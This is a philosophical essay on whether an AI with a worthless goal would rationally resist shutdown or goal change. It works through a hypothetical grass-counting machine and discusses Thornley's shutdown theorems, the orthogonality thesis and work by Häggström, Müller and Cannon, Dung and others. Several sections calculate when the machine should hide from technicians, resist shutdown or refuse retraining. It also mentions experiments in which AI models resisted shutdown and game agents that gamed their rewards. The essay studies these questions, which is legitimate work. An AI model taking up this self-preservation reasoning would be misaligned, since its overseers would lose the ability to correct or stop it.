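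Tarsney's model and Gallow's differ mainly over whether sitting still is equivalent to being switched off. Tarsney treats them as the same and calls this an idealisation. In Gallow's model they are different worlds, and Sia may care which one she is in. Tarsney's treatment suits the counter better, because the counter cares only about the lawn. But Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its goals won't change, which the counter can't be with technicians on the way. Tarsney also compares being alive with being destroyed, rather than resisting with giving in. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so an agent can seldom rank its options in this way.

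Thorstad raises a problem for arguments that work by counting options. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 which suggests that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has shut down can only stay as it is. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent does better to enter it under most rewards. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that telling a dangerous machine about Dreamland could make it harmless. It is more sensible to think that an agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states open to an agent is a poor guide to what it will do.

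### Promoting a goal, and having more than one

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that we can't say what agents have instrumental reason to do without an account of what it takes to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal by making success more likely, but this doesn't specify the baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if they send no follow-up emails. Doing nothing promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

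Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act. Suppose the chance of a full count is 10 per cent if the counter accepts shutdown, 50 per cent if it hides, and 60 per cent if it asks its owners for another week. Hiding promotes the count compared with accepting shutdown, but not compared with asking. Reasons then become comparative too. Sharadin describes a man called Brett who, almost whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. That reason matters only if Brett is likely to face that choice. Sharadin is mainly concerned with machines that acquire vast resources, but the same point applies to resisting shutdown. A machine's reason to resist may be only a reason to resist rather than submit, which matters little if the machine can do better by asking.

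On another account, an act promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal more closely. Counting one more blade does this, but hiding in the shed doesn't, because it doesn't advance the count. If this were the only way to promote a goal, the counter would have no instrumental reason to hide, which is hard to believe. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually allow that raising the probability of success also promotes a goal, which makes the comparisons necessary again. Sharadin's demand is a good corrective to loose talk about "a reason to survive", but it doesn't change the calculation in blades, since expected utility already compares each option with the others.

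Thorstad's other objection is that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Suppose the counter also has the final goal of respecting its owners' decisions, and that this matters as much to it as 5,000 blades. Resisting shutdown is worth 5,500 even if it has no other downsides, while accepting it is worth 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000, so the counter should accept.

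A goal that opposes survival counts against resisting just as any other loss would, so the limit is again 4,500 blades. If respecting its owners were worth only 4,000 blades to the counter, it should resist. It should also resist if it had enough to gain. With 100,000 blades at stake instead of 10,000, an even chance of success would justify giving up as many as 49,500. Decent secondary goals therefore lead an agent to accept shutdown only if they matter enough to it, compared with what it could achieve by surviving.

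### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it, and these acts change only the probability that someone presses it. Thornley's First Theorem is that, under certain conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen if it is shut down.

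There are six conditions. The agent's preferences are transitive. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a correspondingly lower chance of the second. It is indifferent to shifts in probability between prospects it ranks equally. Finally, it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, if all else is equal.

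Suppose the chance that somebody presses the counter's button is 10 per cent if the counter tries to prevent it, 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, and 90 per cent if it tries to get the button pressed. If the counter stays on, it will count 10,000 blades. The table gives the expected number of blades for two things that might happen if it shuts down.

| What follows shutdown | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
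|---|---|---|---|
| The count ends at 1,000 | **9,100** | 5,500 | 1,900 |
| A faster machine counts 20,000 | 11,000 | 15,000 | **19,000** |

The counter has the same goal in both rows, but it resists shutdown in one and seeks it in the other because it cares about the blades and not about itself. The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise expected utility.

An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about shutdown, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that this will be rare. Suppose the counter could complete zero to five patches of lawn in either a short life or a long one, and that for each length it prefers more patches to fewer. If its preferences are transitive and have no gaps, each short life can tie with at most one long life. So at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the counter has a preference about the rest.

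The First Theorem leaves out what an agent gives up by interfering. The Third Theorem shows that an agent with even a little patience will sometimes give something up to interfere. Suppose the counter would rather finish 6 patches today and 9 tomorrow than 7 on each day, and would rather finish 7 on each day than finish 7 today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 6 today and 9 tomorrow to 7 today followed by shutdown. It will therefore finish one patch fewer today in order to be running tomorrow, and a more patient agent will give up more.

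None of this shows that a rational agent must resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions the condition about interference, using the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares whether it defies a request could likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop if someone asks it to. Thornley doubts that engineers could be confident they had trained an aversion to defying requests that was strong and general enough. That is a reason for engineers to worry, but it doesn't make the aversion irrational.

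An agent can also pursue a goal without protecting itself if its preferences have gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent tries to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, without favouring more time or less. If it can press a button to extend its life from two steps to five and collect more coins, it presses the button only half the time. It pursues its goal competently in one sense, but it collects fewer coins than an agent that always presses the button.

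The experiments reviewed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* found that some AI models resisted shutdown in some settings, though much less often, or never, when their instructions were clear enough. These results don't settle whether resisting was rational, just as the number of people who run back into burning houses for their belongings doesn't show that they are right to do so.

### When survival and the goal come apart

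In Gallow's case of the two buttons, an agent who wants to press the left button needs to survive but doesn't need to keep that goal. Pressing either button makes her want to press the other one next, so she will alternate, and in ten presses she will press the left button five times. If somebody destroyed her after the first press, she would press it only once. But if she protected her goal by pressing only the right button, she would never press the left one.

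If the counter's owners say they will scrap it tonight unless it accepts a new goal, it cannot protect both itself and its current goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) say that a rational agent facing such a choice should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to turn out better by its current goal. They imagine a machine that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It changes its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it will then make more paperclips than if they turned it off.

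By this rule, the counter's answer depends on the new goal. Suppose again that it has ten days left and counts 1,000 blades a day. If the new goal would have it count for half of each day from tomorrow, it will reach 1,000 + 9 × 500 = 5,500 blades. If it refuses, it will reach only 1,000, so it should accept. If the new goal is only to water flowers, it will count 1,000 blades either way and has no reason to prefer surviving. If the new goal is to dig up the lawn, the counter should choose to be scrapped, as long as there is some chance that someone else would finish the count.

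A series of compromises made to survive can defeat the goal they were meant to protect. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a machine that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and both change their goals to value the two equally. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. Each change was rational by the goal the paperclip machine had at the time, but the result is as bad as possible by its original goal. To prevent this, when it first changed its goal, it should have made itself strongly averse to any later change that would be a loss by the original one.

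An agent may even have reason to destroy itself in order to protect its goal. Miller and colleagues' paperclip machine, having come to care about people, worries that its earlier self hid a mechanism that will change it back. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 by its new goal if the goal lasts and −90 if it reverts, and that destroying itself is worth 0. With a probability of reversion $r$, continuing is worth

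$$10(1-r) - 90r = 10 - 100r,$$

so it should destroy itself if $r$ is more than 10 per cent. In the story, the machine decides that the risk is too low.

A successor with the same goal makes the counter's survival unnecessary, but only if the successor is reliable. Suppose the replacement counts 1,200 blades a day and takes a day to install, so that it has eight days to work. If it really does share the counter's goal, the total will be 1,000 + 8 × 1,200 = 10,600, which is better than the 10,000 that the counter would reach alone. If it has some other goal, the total will be 1,000. Stepping aside is better when the probability $s$ that it shares the goal satisfies

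$$1{,}000 + 9{,}600\,s > 10{,}000,$$

which requires $s$ to be above about 94 per cent. A counter that is less sure than this should prefer to do the job itself, even though the replacement is faster and the counter places no value on its own survival.

### Reasons to survive that do not come from the goal

An agent whose goal is worthless may still have a life worth living. If the counter could enjoy warm weather or the gardener's company, destroying it would deprive it of these things, whatever the count is worth. Like the safety of the child near the pond, this would be a reason to survive but not to keep its goal. It might even be a reason to give the goal up. A soldier who doubts his cause and knows that the other side will spare him has a good reason to surrender. An agent's other final goals can also give it a reason to survive, and perhaps to give up the doubtful goal, as long as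 it could still pursue them afterward.

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that many desires assume that one will be alive. Someone may want a warm coat for next winter only because they expect to be alive then, so the desire gives them no reason to stay alive. Desires of this kind can't settle whether to go on living. Williams called the desires that can settle this question categorical desires. A woman who wants to finish a symphony doesn't want this merely on condition that she is still alive, so the desire gives her a reason to stay alive.

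The counter's desire to have the lawn counted has the same form, since it isn't conditional on the counter still being around. Williams's distinction therefore explains how even a pointless goal can motivate an agent to stay alive, but it doesn't show that the goal is worth living for. Raz would say that wanting to finish the symphony supports staying alive only if the symphony is worth finishing, or if working on it is good for her.

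Williams took his title from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has come to bore her, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. She no longer wants anything that would give her a reason to go on living. An agent that gives up its only goal is in a similar position, except that it need not be bored or unhappy.

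A person who doubts one goal usually has others. A missionary who loses his faith at sixty may still want to see his sister's orchard bear fruit, and that desire gives him a reason to live that doesn't depend on his faith. The prospect of new desires doesn't give the counter such a reason. Williams thought that the hope of living forever could appeal to someone only if the future life were suitably related to the aims they now have in wanting to survive. If the technicians make the counter care about flowers, the same machine will have plenty to do next week, but nothing it wants now gives it a reason to look forward to that.

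## Whether greater intelligence would expose a worthless goal

Suppose the counter becomes far more intelligent than any human. It might see that counting grass is pointless and stop, and then it would no longer want to survive for the sake of the count. Or it might keep counting and get better at hiding from the technicians.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom thinks the second outcome is possible. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning and prediction, which can serve any goal. One of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. For instance, an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

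Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis that leaves out goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for it to handle. He argues that if no highly intelligent machine could have the goal of counting grass, then even a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would be unable to build one, and a human society that spent a million years trying would also fail. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and it is hard to see what would make them true.

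However, his argument is about which agents can exist, and he sets aside how their goals might change over time. Someone could agree that engineers can build a brilliant grass counter and still expect it to lose interest in counting grass after thinking about that goal for a year.

Evidence about clever people doesn't settle this. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved badly include the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, so they had reasons to leave that didn't depend on moral insight. Nearly all of these people also cared about others to begin with, so their intelligence had that concern to build on,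 whereas the counter cares only about grass.

### Whether an agent that can plan can question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to question its goals. They reconstruct the standard argument for such a threat like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
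2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind people have, because we expect to lose control of a machine that far outperforms us at almost everything. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

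Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them, so a machine better than people at almost everything should be able to as well. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program may play superbly, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and can't threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would need to be able to step back from the game, as an adult does when letting a child win so that both have fun.

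This objection applies to self-preservation. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program that can realise it won't win if somebody turns it off, but can't realise that some things are more important than winning. Both thoughts require it to consider things outside the game, and Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow one and not the other. Similarly, the counter can't decide to hide unless it understands that the technicians have plans and that its existence affects the count. If it understands that much, it can presumably ask whether the count is worth the effort.

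Müller and Cannon consider four ways such an agent might still keep its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, or able to but never do so. It might reflect without ever revising the goal, or revise it and then not act on the new one. They reply that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that intelligent agents can revise their goals, but not that they all would. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with any number of machines that revise their goals, as long as there could also be one that doesn't.

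### How a paperclip maximizer compares goals

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would. He thinks it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean what a system acts to achieve. But he expects that reflection would rarely or never change its goal.

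Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and because it is still a paperclip maximizer, it judges them by which would lead to more paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as giving in to a threat.

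The machine in this example considers the alternative and correctly works out what would happen, so it is neither stupid nor incurious. Häggström therefore sees no need for a separate kind of intelligence that would make it change its mind.

He treats the Go program similarly. The program can consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility", but may conclude that it doesn't. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing everyone has none as long as the number of wins stays the same. He points out that a more intelligent agent is *less* likely to accept a false claim, just as it is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

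This answer to Müller and Cannon is too quick, because their point was not about wins at Go. Someone who calls the counter's work worthless doesn't mean that it will lead to fewer counted blades, and a superintelligent counter would know this. Häggström sees the problem and imagines giving "negative utility" a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as a decrease in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The Go program could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but he expects it to respond, "Yes, but so what".

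Both sides can accept that the counter might understand what people mean when they call its goal worthless, and might even agree with them. They disagree about whether it could agree and still carry on counting.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine built to maximize paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if the machine switched goals for that reason, its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips. It must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. Häggström admits that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a final goal can withstand any amount of insight, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

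### Facts about worth

Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the orthogonality thesis could say that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligent machine would have nothing to discover. Defenders can also accept that some goals are better, as long as they deny that an agent that knew this would have to care.

Moral realism is roughly the view that moral judgments can be true or false and that some are true. Similarly, a realist about worth holds that there are facts about which goals are worth pursuing. *Against Coercion* (2026) and other works use realism to predict what machines would do. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a machine vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that if it were really rational it would start pursuing pleasure. Objections make its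 author less confident of this, leaving their credence in the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent. *Against Coercion* claims that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

Realism doesn't support these predictions by itself. Each argument also requires the machine to be "really rational" or "a genuine moral agent", and only this condition gets the machine to act. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, treats moral reasoning, the intention to do what is right, and critical reflection on one's own moral framework as three separate capacities. On this view, a machine could reason about morality without intending to do what is right. It could work out that counting grass is worthless, as it might work out the distance to the moon, and continue counting.

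### Whether knowing the facts would move the counter

Motivational internalism is the view that judging that one ought to do something is necessarily connected to being motivated to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) begins with the ordinary experience that a woman who thinks she ought to keep a promise usually feels some pull to keep it. If she then decides that helping a stranger is more important, she usually feels a pull to do that instead. Beliefs about medicine are different, since someone can believe that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection and have no inclination to take it.

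If realism and internalism are both true, and a sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what is worthwhile, a superintelligent counter might have to stop counting. Häggström calls this combination of views, as applied to morality, the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and accepts that it would defeat most of his argument. All three parts are necessary. If there were no facts about worth, the counter's judgments might still motivate it, but intelligence wouldn't lead it to any particular judgment. If there were such facts but it couldn't discover them, they wouldn't affect what it did. If it discovered them but they didn't motivate it, it would keep counting.

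Even a machine that always did what morality required might go on counting grass, because morality may not forbid counting it on an empty lawn. To stop the machine, the connection between moral judgment and motivation would have to extend to judgments about what is worth doing. That is not far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also tend to be moved when they judge that something is good for them or that they have a reason to do it. But it is an additional claim, and most of the debate about superintelligence concerns goals that would kill people.

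Recognizing that a goal is worthless would also have to produce a motive strong enough to override the agent's other desires. The philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the view that anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else, and moral realists don't need it. They can allow that someone may grasp a moral fact and remain unmoved because of irrationality or a deeper feature of their motivation. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs sometimes motivate by themselves, because an agent might have a stronger desire that outweighs that motivation. Seeing that counting is worthless might give the counter only a slight inclination to stop, too weak to outweigh its desire to count.

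### The amoralist

Dung argues that even a very strong version of internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence with bad goals. On this version, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The usual objection is the amoralist, someone who understands morality but doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives students good advice, but feels no inclination to follow it.

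Internalists usually accept that there could be such a professor, but deny that the professor *sincerely judges* certain acts to be wrong. On one account, such a person uses the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what judgments will cause. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can say that it never really judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

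The grass counter might likewise write an excellent essay on why counting grass is pointless, predict which passages would persuade its owners, and still hide from them so that it could keep counting.

Dung's argument is convincing if the professor lacks only the motive. Some philosophers think that an unmoved person also lacks some understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes virtue theorists, including John McDowell, who hold that anyone who fully understands a situation in light of how to live is necessarily motivated by that understanding. On this view, the professor has missed something, and one could argue that a superintelligent machine would see it.

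Bostrom answers that a machine could be a superb planner even if it lacked some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. *The domain of orthogonality*, a reply to him, argues that to turn everyone into paperclips, a machine would have to predict how people would resist, and that it couldn't do this well without understanding the morals that guide them. If moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, the post argues, this understanding would lead the machine to change its plans. But predicting what people will do because of a belief doesn't require sharing it. An atheist can know when her neighbours will fast, and what would make them break the fast, without coming to believe in God. The post acknowledges that a machine might gain only implicit knowledge of moral truths and that this might not motivate it.

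Philosophers disagree widely about this. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards the opposing view. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would accept or lean towards both, but the true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

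### Totschnig on revising final goals

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal. He calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own goal, and he thinks machines could be autonomous in this sense. Most writers on the subject disagree, because they assume an agent's goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world. He gives two arguments against that assumption.

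One argument is that what a goal means to an agent depends on what the agent believes. Totschnig, drawing on the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether something still counts as a paperclip if a paperclip-making machine has used up all the paper and all the people who could have clipped it. A technical definition wouldn't remove the difficulty. Scientists define a metre in terms of light, a vacuum and a second, and a machine that found their theories confused would have to reinterpret any goal stated in metres. We would have the same trouble with an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

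The grass-counting agent might therefore revise its idea of a blade, deciding that seedlings count or that a blade cut in half counts twice. But it could do this without asking whether the total matters. The meaning of a goal can change as the agent learns, and the new goal can be just as pointless.

The other argument, from Totschnig, is that a machine with general intelligence would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He considers this incontrovertible, but it has the same gap as the argument from realism. A machine could know that a goal needs a justification and pursue it without one. A man may know that he has no grounds for disliking a colleague and still go out of his way to avoid her.

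In her reply, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) agrees that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid about paperclips, but she isn't convinced that this shows such a thing is impossible. She also questions whether an autonomous agent has to be able to change its final goal. A machine with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough and then turn to something else, and most people would call it autonomous.

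Dennis nevertheless expects that people will build machines that change their goals. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly alter its goal might do so by mistake. Machines also have to take shortcuts because they can't evaluate every option. A machine that doesn't always choose the option with the highest expected utility might even change its goal deliberately. This is a good reason to doubt that real machines will keep their goals forever, but it gives us less reason to expect their goals to improve, since a mistake could replace one worthless goal with another.

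### How machines get their goals

Even if a superintelligence could have a bad goal, it might be very unlikely to have one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes, as classical decision theory does, an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's more specific suggestion that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, machines that became generally intelligent would tend to acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that machines could have these abilities without a desire to use them.

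He also has a positive argument based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get as much reward as it can. Designers choose what to reward and can train a sophisticated system to pursue almost anything, including the score in a video game. Some systems have found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, such as going round in circles forever. Being very good at getting points didn't give them a more sensible goal.

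These systems had no general understanding of the world, so Totschnig could say that they couldn't have seen what was wrong with going in circles. Dung leaves open whether designers could use any reward they chose to train a machine to handle a wide range of complex real tasks. If only some rewards would work, the training that made a machine generally intelligent would also limit the goals it could have.

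### Predicting a revision and judging its absence

Bostrom's thesis concerns whether a superintelligent counter would give up its goal, which depends on how such machines work. It doesn't address whether keeping the goal would be irrational, which is a question about reasons. He can therefore say that the thesis might be true even if a fully rational agent would recognise objective moral facts and act on them.

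Häggström's paperclip maximizer therefore doesn't show that it is rational to keep a worthless goal. A follower of Hume can accept the prediction and find nothing to criticise, while someone who agrees with Raz or Parfit can accept it and still think that the machine, though a brilliant planner, has no good reason for anything it does.

A change of goal also would not show that the old one was worthless, since the counter might have changed its goal by mistake. We would learn more if many superintelligent machines started with different goals and ended up with the same one. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes the possible end points of such changes. Almost any goal could be an end point if the orthogonality thesis is right, there may be only one if the Tall Order is true, and there could also be some number in between. If the machines had reasoned independently, their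 agreement would be some evidence that the shared goal was worth having. The evidence would be weaker if the same company had trained them all, or if the new goal was just easier to achieve.

Whether the counter is rational depends partly on what it believes. If it sincerely judges that it has no reason to count but hides from the technicians anyway, it is acting against its own judgment, like a person who lights a cigarette while thinking they shouldn't. Most philosophers would call that irrational whether or not the judgment is true. But if the counter can only report what people mean by "worthless", as the professor reports what people call wrong, it isn't acting against any judgment of its own. Its critics would then have to show that it is missing a reason, and it may be intelligent enough to understand their argument perfectly without being moved by it.
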